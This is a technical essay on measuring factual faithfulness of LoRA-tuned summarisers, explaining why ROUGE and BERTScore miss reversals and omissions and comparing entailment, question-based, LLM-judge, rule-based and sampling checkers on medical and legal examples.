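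A reversal lowers the scores only slightly because each of the reference's 14 words has an identical or nearly identical partner in it. "Not" affects recall directly only if it is the closest match for some reference word. In precision, it is one of 16 terms and still contributes its similarity to its best match. As an invented example, suppose identical words have a similarity of 0.98, "reduce" and "reduces" have 0.95, and "does" and "not" each have 0.8 with their best matches. Recall is then 0.98 and precision is 0.96.

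Adding "not" to a sentence may change the embeddings of the words around it too little to lower the score. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) reviews research which found that models like BERT give the word too little weight. In one experiment, BERT had to fill in a category, as in "a robin is a ...". When the researcher added "not", BERT still supplied the category that fitted the original sentence.

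Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, argue that better token matching won't help, because metrics should measure whether one text entails the other rather than how similar they are. In their example, the reference is about 50,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine, and the output is about 5 Ukrainian soldiers wounded in Russia. The two are very similar in meaning, in that they concern the same war and the same kind of event, but the output is badly wrong.

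### Tests on swapped roles and negation

Zhang and colleagues tested role swaps on PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". Some pairs are true paraphrases and others only look like them. They measured the probability that a true paraphrase scores higher than a false one, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Score | Ordinary question pairs | PAWS |
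|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| BERTScore | 0.761 | 0.685 |

BERTScore clearly does best, but it still scores a false paraphrase above a true one in almost a third of comparisons. *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) used a cruder test, swapping neighbouring words in summaries. The swaps never changed ROUGE-1, and BERTScore was higher for the intact summary only about 60% of the time.

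Results on negation seem to conflict. In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) made one change at a time to machine translations, such as a negation or an antonym, and checked whether each score fell. Chen and Eger report that recent scores such as BERTScore mostly passed this test more than 95% of the time. But in their own test, on a set of errors that included negations and wrong numbers, BERTScore, BLEU and ROUGE did no better than chance, and sometimes worse.

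DEMETR compares the wrong sentence with the same sentence without the error, while Chen and Eger compare it with a correct paraphrase. For example, if the reference is "Emerging economies will remain weak", a good metric should score "Emerging markets will remain weak" higher than "Emerging economies won't remain weak". Chen and Eger's test is closer to practice, because a developer never has a corrected copy of the output to compare it with. So BERTScore probably does respond to a negation, but the effect is small enough for an ordinary difference in wording to hide it.

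Anschütz and colleagues found that, on the DEMETR sentences, a common sentence-embedding model had a sensitivity of 0.14 to negation, compared with 0.20 to shuffling all the words and 0.98 to substituting an unrelated translation. BLEURT-20, a score trained on human ratings, had a sensitivity of 0.15 to negation. They then trained a smaller version of BLEURT on negated sentences, and its sensitivity to negation rose to 0.93. But the new score's sensitivity was only 0.09 to changed numbers and 0.02 to pronouns of the wrong gender.

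The closest test to medical summarising is *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026). Ha, Favre and Portet had language models write conclusions for 81 published meta-analyses from the abstracts of the studies that each one pooled. In one version, they first negated the factual claims in the abstracts. Conclusions by Gemini Flash 2.5 had an average BERTScore of 0.855 against the published ones when the abstracts were genuine and 0.845 when they were negated. A panel of three language models, grading from 0 to 5 with written criteria, gave 3.16 with genuine abstracts and 1.01 with negated ones.

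In five of the seven set-ups Ha and colleagues tested, conclusions from negated evidence had slightly higher BERTScores than those from the original evidence. BERTScore can therefore stay about the same when most of the medical content is wrong. The experiment doesn't measure how often models reverse findings, because the models were mostly summarising the evidence they were given.

Word-overlap and embedding-similarity metrics may miss errors even when a summary contains many of them. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) used GPT-4o to plant an error in every sentence of the reference summaries, changing as few words as possible. ROUGE-L and BERTScore scores barely fell.

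### Missing text

These metrics can also miss harmful omissions. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, cut the ends off human-written news summaries and compared the average scores before and after. ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and the precision and F versions of BERTScore did not reliably rank the shortened summaries lower. Precision can rise after a cut if the lost words had no good match in the reference.

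*Information Satisfaction* (2026) reports a similar weakness with newer tests. No reference-based score reliably distinguished partial summaries from complete ones, and BERTScore and the overlap scores fell steadily as the researchers lengthened the prose. These scores may therefore fail to penalize a summary that leaves out whether a drug worked, while marking down a careful one for its length.

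### What LoRA's higher ROUGE score means

Papers on adapters rely heavily on these scores. Liao and colleagues include BERTScore in their evaluation of Magical, and Shernazarov and colleagues used only scores of this kind. In the latter study, LoRA beat full fine-tuning on BERTScore as well as ROUGE-1. Its BERTScore on the largest model was 63.98, compared with 62.42 for full fine-tuning, and it also led at both smaller model sizes. Each result is an average of three training runs that differed by only about 0.2 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

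The comparison may still have been uneven. Shernazarov and colleagues searched for the best learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) for LoRA, but list a standard value for full fine-tuning. On the smallest model, full fine-tuning scored 34.47 on ROUGE-1, below even prompt tuning at 35.56. This suggests to me that full fine-tuning could have done better with other settings.

LoRA's lead over full fine-tuning on the largest model is also small when converted into words. Outputs were limited to 150 tokens, or roughly 100 words, and the abstracts averaged about 200 words. At those lengths, LoRA's ROUGE-1 of 43.52 corresponds to about 65 words shared with the abstract, and full fine-tuning's 40.67 to about 61. The four extra words could be the name of a drug and its effect, or just "the", "of", "patients" and "was".

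A wrongly added "not" would lower the LoRA score by about 0.14 points. But if the abstract contains a "not" that the output hasn't already matched, even in a sentence about something else, the same mistake would raise the score by about 0.5 points.

The study is therefore good evidence that LoRA can learn to imitate the wording of abstracts in less time than full fine-tuning, with training on the largest model taking 25 hours instead of 71. Nobody checked the summaries for errors, so we can't tell from the higher score whether LoRA reversed more or fewer findings than full fine-tuning.

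### Why developers still use these scores

The scores are quick to compute. Zhang and colleagues scored 192.5 pairs of texts per second with BERTScore on one consumer graphics card, and BLEU is faster still. With the same software and settings, the same texts always get the same score. A developer can compute the scores after every stage of training and quickly spot a model that has started to write about the wrong topic.

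These scores are also somewhat related to correctness. In *Clinical Text Summarization*, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) had ten physicians compare GPT-4's summaries of radiology reports, patients' questions and doctors' progress notes with summaries by human experts. Of the automatic scores, BERTScore and MEDCON, which compares medical concepts, most closely tracked the physicians' views on correctness, and BLEU most closely tracked their views on completeness.

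But the correlations were only about 0.2, so even the best scores accounted for roughly 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in the physicians' rankings. The human-written references may be part of the reason, since the physicians found more errors in them than in GPT-4's summaries. Some of the human experts had confused left and right in radiology reports, and a model that gets the side right scores lower when the reference has it wrong.

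Van Veen and colleagues also found that a score could favour one kind of model. FLAN-T5, which generally did best among the open models tuned with QLoRA, scored very well on BLEU but less well on metrics meant to capture meaning.

### How a good correlation can hide reversals

Even a much higher correlation wouldn't guarantee that a score catches reversals. Suppose that summaries vary in general quality with a standard deviation of 1, and that an automatic score measures this quality perfectly. A share p of them also contain a reversal, regardless of their general quality. Human reviewers take off d points for it, while the automatic score takes off none. The correlation between the score and the reviewers' marks is then

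1 / √(1 + p(1 − p)d²)

A score can correlate well with reviewers' ratings and still miss every reversal of meaning. Suppose 2% of summaries contain a reversal, reviewers take off three standard deviations for it, and the score matches their ratings in every other respect. The correlation is then 0.92, which would satisfy most developers, and it is higher still if reversals are rarer.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested eight embedding models on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.87 with the human ratings. Cao then took pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent and added a negated copy of the first sentence. In about 23% of cases, the models rated the negated copy as closer to the original than the near-paraphrase was. For "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", one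 model gave the negated version a similarity of 0.94 and a good paraphrase 0.82.

Averaging over many outputs makes a score look more reliable. When Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on translations from German into English, its correlation with human ratings was 0.999 for whole translation systems but 0.550 for individual sentences. The gap is only a rough guide because the two figures use different correlation coefficients, but the sentence-level figure is more relevant to reversals of meaning, which occur in individual sentences.

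The same averaging can hide a difference in error rates when a developer compares two adapters. Suppose one reverses a finding in 3% of its summaries and the other in 1%. At 0.14 points per reversal, their average ROUGE-1 scores would differ by about 0.003 points. In Shernazarov and colleagues' study, retraining the best LoRA model with different random seeds produced a standard deviation of 0.18 points, about sixty times that difference.

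## Checking each statement against the source automatically

A developer needs to check statements individually to find one reversed finding among many correct sentences. Automatic checkers compare each statement with the source, much as the reviewer did in the newborn and temple cases, so they don't need a reference summary. Some are small models trained to recognise entailment. Others answer the same questions from both texts and compare the answers, or prompt a large language model to judge each statement. Checkers catch reversals more easily than misattributions, because a misattributed claim can consist entirely of words from the source.

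### Claims, passages and thresholds

An automatic checker can judge the output one sentence or one claim at a time. Judging whole sentences is simplest, but a sentence with two correct claims and one wrong one may get a middling score. Splitting the sentence into single claims avoids this but can lose context. If a summary reports that 40% of patients improved in a trial of one drug, a careless split leaves "40% of patients improved", which a passage about a different drug could support.

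The reliability of a check also depends on how much source text is compared with the statement. A single sentence is easy to compare, but it may not contain all the evidence. In the Cochrane review, for example, the meaning of "the pain" depends on the surrounding text and figures. Using the whole document provides all the evidence, but also includes more passages that seem to support the statement but don't.

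Most checkers return a number between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the threshold for a pass. Raising the threshold catches more errors but causes more false alarms. The method of combining sentence scores can matter as much. Suppose the three sentences of the newborn summary score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the summary would pass if the developer used the average, 0.62, even though one sentence reverses the source's meaning, but it would fail if the developer used the lowest score.

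*CHI* (2026) raises another objection to single scores. Three wrong names lower the score as much as three wrong numbers, although the two kinds of error need different fixes. A developer should therefore store the label and error type of every claim, even if a report to management shows only one figure.

### Entailment models

An entailment model takes a source passage and a claim and returns probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers first tried this on summaries in 2019, with models trained on general sentence pairs. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) recounts that those models transferred poorly to summaries.

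SummaC, published in 2022, works better because it compares texts of the size the models were trained on. It pairs each summary sentence s with every source sentence d and keeps the best result:

score(s) = max over d of P(d entails s)

In the simplest version, a summary's score is the average of its sentences' scores. AlignScore, from 2023, uses source passages of about 350 tokens instead of single sentences, and its training set has 4.7 million examples. MiniCheck, from 2024, uses models much smaller than GPT-4, trained on examples created with GPT-4. These models came close to GPT-4's accuracy and cost much less to run.

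Small checking models make very large audits practical. *Med-V1* (2026) describes one for biomedical text. Its developers ran it on about 57,000 pairs of a statement in a clinical guideline and the article it cites, then examined 100 of the pairs that the model flagged as disagreeing. Such a sample can reveal false alarms, but not how many bad citations the model missed.

An entailment model should label the reversed clinical sentence a contradiction under a broad interpretation of "the pain" in the Cochrane conclusion, and neutral under a narrow one. The probability of entailment is low in both cases, so the sentence fails if the developer requires entailment. If the developer rejects only contradictions, the sentence could pass under the narrow interpretation.

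*Faithful by Design* (2026) evaluated summaries of clinical trials written for several audiences and found that unsupported claims were the most common failure and the hardest for entailment scores to detect. The paper explains that a claim can have no basis in a source without contradicting it, and recommends using entailment scores for screening rather than exact measurement.

A passage can also seem to support a statement but be too weak to do so. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) warns that a checker may accept a correlation reported in a medical passage as evidence that a treatment works. For example, if a source states that patients who took a drug died less often, the statement "the drug prevents deaths" matches the source's topic and direction but adds a causal claim.

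### Why misattributions are harder

According to the LoRA summary, the High Court ruled article 134-B inapplicable. To reject this claim, a checker has to work out that the matching words in the judgment express Tatachari's position, that "us" in "urged before us" means the Supreme Court, and that the High Court had decided the opposite.

The clinical reversal is easier to detect because it contains "not" and the matching source sentence doesn't. The legal claim's terms "High Court", "article 134 B", "not" and "apply" all occur in the judgment, and the error is only in how the claim connects them.

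A checker could also find the High Court's ruling on the 1914 sale, overlook which sale it concerns and label the claim entailed.

Taking the best match over all passages makes this worse in long documents. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts a certain false claim in 0.5% of comparisons with irrelevant or misleading passages. If the source has 200 such passages and the mistakes are independent, the chance that the checker accepts the claim at least once is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Independence is unrealistic, but the risk still grows with the number of passages. In a court judgment full of similar sentences about one article of law, for example, the checker has many chances to match a wrong claim to one of them.

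Replacing a name with one from outside the source is much easier to detect. *SEVA* (2026) describes a model that checks whether sources support claims. In one example, the model rejected a claim that Marie Curie discovered penicillin when the source named Alexander Fleming. The paper suggests stricter matching for proper nouns to catch subtler changes, but this wouldn't help in the temple case, because both the High Court and Tatachari appear in the source.

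A better remedy is to check the attribution separately, as the reviewer did. The checker first finds who holds the position in the best-matching passage, then compares that name with the one in the claim, and finally compares the content.

### Putting questions to both texts

If two texts contain the same information, they should give the same answers to the same questions. Raha, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Examination Framework*, build a checker on this idea. A language model writes ten questions from the source and ten from the output, all with the answer "yes" in the text they come from. It then answers each question from the other text with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The answers produce three scores:

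coverage = 100 − % of source questions that the output leaves at "don't know"

conformity = 100 − % of source questions that the output answers "no"

consistency = 100 − % of output questions that the source leaves at "don't know"

Low coverage indicates omissions, low conformity indicates contradictions, and low consistency indicates additions. These definitions have a gap, which can be seen from some questions about the two cases and the answers a careful reader would give.

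| Question | Written from | Answer from the other text | Score it lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does venepuncture spare some babies a repeat puncture? | Cochrane review | Don't know | Coverage |
| Does a sweet solution reduce the pain of heel lance? | Cochrane review | No | Conformity |
| Does a sweet solution leave the pain of heel lance unchanged? | LoRA summary | No | None |
| Did the High Court hold that article 134-B governed the suit? | Judgment | No | Conformity |
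| Did the High Court rule that article 134-B does not apply? | LoRA summary | No | None |

A "no" to a question written from the output means that the source contradicts the output, but it lowers none of the scores. If "the pain" is read narrowly, the third answer becomes "don't know", which lowers consistency, so the framework penalises the sentence for being unsupported but not for being false. The reversal still lowers conformity if one of the ten questions written from the source concerns it. If the model picks ten of 40 equally likely questions about a long judgment, the chance that it picks any particular one is 25%.

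A developer can easily fix this by counting every "no" to an output question as a contradiction, since the model has already produced the answers. Outputs are also short, so ten questions cover most of their claims.

Misattributions should be checked with open questions instead of yes-or-no questions. "Did the High Court rule that article 134-B does not apply?" already includes the wrong speaker, and a model that finds the matching phrase in the judgment may answer "yes". The open question "Who said that article 134-B does not apply to the present case?" has the answer "the High Court" in the summary and "Tatachari" in the judgment. QAGS, an earlier checker from 2020, asks open questions and compares the two answers.

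Raha and colleagues allow only questions with the answer "yes" because those answers are more likely to stay the same when a model answers again from the same text. In their test, 99.4% did. When they let the model write questions whose answer should be "don't know", only 22.3% of the answers stayed the same, because most of the questions turned out to be answerable.

To validate the method, they compared its mismatched answers with errors marked by experts. In translations from English into Japanese, mismatches corresponded to 78% of the errors that affected meaning and 23% of the others, which mostly concerned grammar and style. They also used FRANK, a collection of news summaries with labelled errors.

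| Error in a FRANK summary | Found | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong relation, such as the wrong verb | 35 | 38 | 92% |
| Wrong person or thing | 144 | 167 | 86% |
| Information from outside the article | 33 | 38 | 87% |
| Wrong link between statements | 7 | 17 | 41% |
| Pronoun that refers to the wrong thing or to nothing | 29 | 85 | 34% |

The 86% match rate for wrong people and things suggests that questions can catch many misattributions. The 34% rate for pronouns is a good reason to replace pronouns with names before checking. These rates may be too high, though, because DeepSeek-V3 wrote and answered the questions and also matched the mismatches to the expert errors. The rates also count only the known errors that the method found, not its false alarms.

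Scores near the top of the scale also need care. All the summarisers that Raha and colleagues tested scored above 98.6 for consistency, while their coverage ranged from 42 to 59. Low coverage is normal for a summary, so writing the source questions from the reviewer's list of essential claims would be more informative, because each "don't know" would then indicate an omission that matters.

### A language model as judge

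A large language model can read the whole source and follow who is speaking, which small entailment models often can't. It is usually prompted to split the output into claims and label each one. *HalluScan* (2026) then scores the output by dividing the number of supported claims by the total. Three of the newborn summary's five claims are supported, so it would score 0.6. It would get the same score if the two faulty claims were trivial.

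The judge in *HalluScan* may use general knowledge as well as the text it receives. This is suitable for checking whether a statement is true, but not whether it is faithful to the source. Such a judge would pass the summary that gave the correct year for Zac Goldsmith's election, 2016, even though the article never mentioned the year. A prompt for checking fidelity should forbid outside knowledge, apart from knowledge of the language.

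Asking a model judge about specific errors works better than asking for a general impression. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes an audit in which a model judge checked 501 medical rewrites for invented facts, altered negation and changed clinical relations, with a yes-or-no flag for each. The negation flag covers the error in the reversed clinical sentence. A judge of legal summaries would need another flag for claims attributed to the wrong speaker. For the temple sentence, the prompt should make the judge quote the relevant passage and name the person whose position it reports before choosing a label. A reviewer can then check the quotation in seconds.

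How often the labels match a human's depends heavily on which model is the judge. *Averaging Bias* compared several judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%. If 10% of labels were wrong and the mistakes were independent, a ten-sentence summary would have a 65% chance of at least one wrong label.

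In *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) found that BERTScore agreed with medical experts more closely than language models used as judges did. In this pilot study, six open models produced 180 summaries of 30 patient records for radiologists. BERTScore had a correlation of 0.610 with the experts' ratings of relevance, compared with 0.585 for the better of two model judges. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, but BERTScore had a clearer lead on structure, at 0.406 against 0.224.

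The comparison also gave BERTScore an advantage, because it scored each summary against one that physicians had written for the same record. The judges had no such reference, and a developer checking new documents wouldn't have one either. The result also doesn't show that BERTScore is good at finding factual errors. Its correlation with the experts' ratings for hallucinations (content that is false or absent from the record) was only 0.226, compared with 0.217 for the judge.

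Both judges used by Vasilev and colleagues found only two of the nine hallucinations experts had identified in one model's summaries. One judge also missed a body temperature of 39.0 °C where the record had 36.6 °C. But the judges did find an invented history of alcohol abuse, and a statement that an ultrasound was "not performed" where the record contained only a referral for one. Today's leading models are far stronger than these judges, which ran on two consumer graphics cards.

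The prompt may have contributed too, because it had the judges rate whole summaries on six criteria at once, and they often confused the criteria. One judge noted that the record didn't support the words "the patient is in serious condition", but took off points for grammar and terminology. If the prompt had asked separately about unsupported claims, the same observation would have counted as a detected error.

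### Fixed rules for a LoRA summariser

A checker can also use explicit rules to compare facts, without asking a language model for a verdict. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) paired such a checker with a summariser. They trained a rank-8 adapter for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital.

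The checker turns every statement in the summary and the patient's record into four parts: a medical entity, an attribute, a value and a time. "Creatinine was 1.2 mg/dL on day 2" becomes (creatinine, lab value, 1.2 mg/dL, day 2). For each summary statement, the checker picks the record statement with the most similar embedding, however low the similarity. It then applies rules that compare numbers and units, look for words such as "no" and "denies", check the order of events, and detect states that cannot occur together. Another rule looks for important record entries missing from the summary.

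Similar embeddings for a sentence and its negation help at this step, although they are a weakness in BERTScore. They pair "antibiotics were not prescribed" with "treated with IV antibiotics for three days", and the negation rule then rejects the pair. The number rule would also reject the wrong temperature that the model judge missed, if the program extracted both values correctly.

The rules should catch the reversal in the newborn case, because the claim and the review's conclusion share an entity and an attribute but differ in negation. The legal claim would pass. Its four parts would be something like article 134-B, application, the present case and no time. The nearest statement, Tatachari's argument, has the same parts and the same "not". The two differ only in who is speaking, and the program discards that before comparing them because none of the four parts records the speaker. A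 medical summary that presented a patient's suspicion as a doctor's diagnosis could pass for the same reason.

On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, the checker had a precision of 0.89, a recall of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.86. These figures don't readily show what share of errors it missed. Two clinicians judged 97 of the 104 summaries consistent with the records, so correct statements must have far outnumbered wrong ones. If precision and recall refer to correct statements, the checker could score well while missing many of the errors.

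Clinicians also reviewed the extracted parts before the checker used them. On an annotated subset, 91.5% of the extractions matched exactly, and common mistakes included missing times and values attached to the wrong attribute. A fully automatic version would pass these mistakes on to the rules. Zeba and colleagues evaluated the adapter and the checker separately, so the result doesn't show whether the adapter reduced errors.

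### Benchmark scores and a flaw in SciFact

Researchers often measure checkers by AUROC, the probability that the checker rates a randomly chosen faulty claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5. In *Just Ask Jev* (2026), a model trained to give well-calibrated probabilities reached about 0.76 and 0.89 on two parts of LLM-AggreFact, a large collection of claims paired with documents. On SummEdits, which contains summaries with small edits, it reached 0.85, which means it still rated the sound claim as more suspicious in 15% of comparisons.

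The score on RAGTruth, a set of answers and summaries in which people marked the errors, rose from 0.79 to 0.88 when the prompt asked specifically about faithfulness instead of asking a general question. Rewording the prompt can therefore help as much as switching to a better model.

Plain-language medical summaries are probably harder to check than these benchmarks, because an entailment model may label even harmless definitions as unsupported. A developer can add a glossary of approved definitions to the source text so the checker treats them as support. It will still flag other unsupported medical claims.

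A checker can also get a high score for the wrong reason. In *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, Kumar (2026) used QLoRA to train three small models to label biomedical claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The claims and evidence came from SciFact, which experts wrote, and HealthVer, which comes from real health queries. With 1,008 training examples, the 7-billion-weight Mistral model got a higher average F1 on SciFact than OpenAI's GPT-4o did without any training on the task.

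| Model | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B with QLoRA | 86.5 | 78.6 | 100.0 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 87.7 | 82.3 | 85.6 |

The perfect score of 100 points to a flaw in the SciFact data. In the version Kumar used, which follows standard practice, the evidence field is empty for every claim that lacks enough information and filled for every other claim. A model can therefore find the right label by checking whether the field contains any text. Without the SciFact scores, the averages are about 82.6 for Mistral and 87.3 for GPT-4o, which reverses their ranking.

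The models trained on SciFact did badly on HealthVer, where the evidence for undecided claims is present but inconclusive. Mistral's average score fell to 44.4, and its score for undecided claims fell to 20.1. After training on the same number of HealthVer examples, Mistral averaged 65.2 on HealthVer and 69.3 on SciFact. Kumar concludes that the flaw, and not just the change of subject matter, caused the drop.

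A developer could expose such shortcuts by running the checker with the sources removed or swapped between claims. If it still predicts the original labels, it isn't comparing the texts. The test matters for summaries because the source is never empty, so a checker that learned to flag claims only when the source is missing would never flag an unsupported addition.

Models trained on one of the two datasets and tested on the other did worst on refuted claims, which include reversals. A smaller model trained on all 10,590 HealthVer examples scored 77.9 on supported SciFact claims but 29.1 on refuted ones. The trained Mistral model misjudged a claim that male prisoners had ten times the self-harm risk of female prisoners, when the evidence reported the reverse. It matched "ten times" but missed that the groups were swapped, which GPT-4o caught.

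### Genuine evidence about the wrong drug

Misattribution is especially dangerous when every individual fact is real. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) studies systems that answer medical questions from documents they retrieve. Suppose a doctor asks about drug X and the search also returns a trial of drug Y. The system might cite the real article and report the trial's results correctly, but attribute them to drug X. A checker that tests only whether the facts appear in the documents will pass this answer.

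In a test of 13 models under the most misleading conditions, the rate of such answers ranged from 8% to 87%. Models fine-tuned for medicine reached 86.7%, and the paper concludes that specialisation made the problem worse. In a deployed system, the rate was 7.8% across 740 drug-disease pairs and 13.6% for recently approved drugs. When the researchers removed drug-specific clinical evidence from the documents, the misattributions disappeared, but the models invented evidence instead.

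These rates don't apply directly to summarising, where nobody asks about a drug that the source may not cover. But a model summarising a review of several drugs can also attach a result to the wrong one. Splitting the summary into statements that omit the drug's name would then cause the check to miss the error, because "the response rate was 40%" is true of some drug in the source.

Caruzzo and colleagues propose also checking whether the cited evidence concerns the drug in the question. Measured against human labels, this check found 98.7% of the misattributions, and 97.0% of its flags were correct. This suggests that the error isn't difficult to detect when a checker looks for it. In the temple case, a similar check would compare the court or lawyer in the claim with the one in the passage.

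An automatic checker should compare the population, dose and outcome in a statement with those in the source, as well as the drug. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a test case about olaparib, a cancer drug. The claim concerns patients whose first treatment has worked, but the evidence is a positive result in patients whose cancer had returned. A checker can identify the drug and the result correctly and still accept this evidence, which is about the wrong patients.

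### Confidence and agreement between samples

Another approach looks for signs of error in the summarising model's own behaviour, without comparing the output to the source. The developer can use the probability the model assigned to the text it wrote, or run the model several times with some randomness and treat disagreement between the outputs as a sign of error.

Semantic entropy measures this disagreement by grouping the samples according to meaning:

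H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the share of samples in group c. If all ten samples agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69.

In the earlier example, the good and bad models gave "not" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after "the drug does". In ten samples, the good model would get the finding right about nine times and the bad one about once. Both sets of samples split nine to one, so both have an entropy of 0.33. Agreement between samples shows how consistently a model makes a claim, but the source may still not support it.

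These signals can still be useful if a model tends to be less consistent when it is wrong. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning strengthens this tendency. They trained three models with 3 to 7 billion weights on three sets of factual questions, using LoRA and two of its variants, and measured how well seven signals separated wrong answers from right ones. The results for Mistral-7B with SelfCheckGPT, which counts how many of ten samples support the main answer, are typical of the agreement signals.

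| Question set | Unadapted model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.736 | 0.792 | 0.794 |
| TriviaQA | 0.797 | 0.900 | 0.846 |
| SQuAD | 0.612 | 0.733 | 0.727 |

The figures are AUROCs. The low-rank methods raised accuracy by at most about six percentage points, so wrong answers became easier to detect but not much rarer. Signals based on the probability of the whole answer also improved. Average uncertainty per token and classifiers trained on the models' internal activations gave mixed results. Full fine-tuning showed the same broad pattern, so the improvement isn't specific to adapters.

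Hu, Zhang and colleagues link the gains from sampling to less variation in answer length. They also tried prompting an unadapted model with examples of short answers, which weakened the signals on NQ-Open and TriviaQA. But on SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage the model receives, prompting alone raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.715 to 0.767, compared with 0.805 after LoRA. SQuAD is the closest of the three to summarising, so it is worth testing prompting alone before attributing better warning signals to the adapter.

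The results may not carry over to summaries. After fine-tuning, the answers to NQ-Open averaged about five tokens. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.98, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.90 and a 100-token summary 0.13, even if both are equally good. Two correct summaries can also include different facts, so disagreement between them need not indicate an error. The developer would have to split the samples into claims and measure agreement on each one.

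Errors learned from training are a bigger problem. If the training references often drop "may" from findings, the adapted model may drop it in every sample, and the samples would then agree perfectly on a claim that is too certain. Agreement between samples doesn't show whether an adapter has made a model more consistent for good or bad reasons.

These signals are therefore better for deciding which claims to check first than for approving claims. Even on SQuAD, where fewer than 10% of answers were wrong, the best agreement signal for the LoRA version of Llama had an average precision of only about 0.34, so a developer who tried to catch a large share of the errors would mostly flag correct answers. Developers can test how well the signals work on their own summaries by planting errors in them.

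*From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes ClinTrace, a system designed for clinical summaries that does use the source. It reads the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model drew on each part of its input while writing. It uses these weights to link each statement to its likely origin and flag statements with little support. In the temple case, the weights would probably point to Tatachari's argument, since the wording comes from there. The system might therefore not flag the statement, but a reviewer who followed the link would see at once whose argument it was.

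## Estimating what the checker misses and planning human review

If a checker flags 10% of a system's summaries, the true error rate could be well above or below 10%, because the checker flags some sound summaries and misses some errors. A developer can measure both kinds of mistake by planting errors in correct summaries, and then adjust the flag rate for them. The adjusted figure is often so uncertain that people still have to read a sample of the outputs.

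### Planting errors in correct summaries

The test starts with outputs that a qualified person has checked against their sources and found correct. The developer copies each output several times and plants one error in each copy, covering all six types of error from the newborn and temple cases. The kidney example below is invented.

| Type | Correct text | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | A sweet solution reduces the pain of heel lance | A sweet solution does not reduce the pain of heel lance |
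| Misattribution | The buyers' lawyer argued that article 134-B did not apply | The High Court held that article 134-B did not apply |
| Wrong entity or number | The scan shows a mass in the left kidney | The scan shows a mass in the right kidney |
| Lost uncertainty | With a sweet solution, venepuncture may hurt less | With a sweet solution, venepuncture hurts less |
| Unsupported addition | A sweet solution reduces the pain | A sweet solution reduces the pain and has no side effects |
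| Harmful omission | Article 134-B applied, but the temple's 12 years had run out | Article 134-B applied |

The planted version should be text that a model could plausibly have written. If it swaps one name for another, both names should appear in the source, because a name from outside the source is much easier to catch.

A language model can make the edits, but a person should check them. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, discarded edits that left the sentence unchanged or cut it short. They also repeated their test with an editing model from a different company, in case their metric was responding to the editor's style instead of the errors. The metric detected 10 of 12 sets of edited texts with the first editor and 11 with the second.

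The developer then runs the checker on the planted copies, the originals and some faithful paraphrases, which are included because some checkers react to any rewording. The catch rate is the share of planted errors the checker flags, and the false-flag rate is the share of originals and paraphrases it flags. A catch should count only if the flag falls on the altered claim, since a checker that flags a fifth of all texts at random would otherwise appear to catch a fifth of the errors.

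A checker's catch rate should be measured separately for each type of error. Suppose a checker catches 95% of reversals and 30% of misattributions. With equal numbers of both, it catches 62.5% of errors overall, but if four fifths of the system's real errors are misattributions and the rest are reversals, it catches only 43%. Small samples also make the measured rates uncertain. A checker that catches 35 of 50 planted errors has a measured rate of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%.

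It is easy to leave omissions out of such a test because there is no wrong sentence to point at. The best detector in *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) recognised added and reordered content well but had lower recall for removed content.

### What published tests have found

Some checkers raise false alarms over harmless changes of wording. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) compares six metrics' scores for summaries before and after GPT-4o rewrote them in seven ways that should preserve their meaning. The summaries covered science fiction stories, computer science papers and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights.

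MiniCheck's scores barely changed for most rewrites, but they were less reliable for negations that keep the meaning, such as changing "the claim was admissible" to "the claim was not inadmissible", especially in the legal summaries. UniEval, another trained metric, was also unreliable on these negations in all three fields. AlignScore's scores for legal summaries fell sharply after paraphrasing, shortening and equivalent negation. A checker's score for legal text may therefore depend on the word "not" itself rather than on what the sentence means. However, nobody confirmed that GPT-4o's rewrites had kept the meaning, so some of the drops may have been justified.

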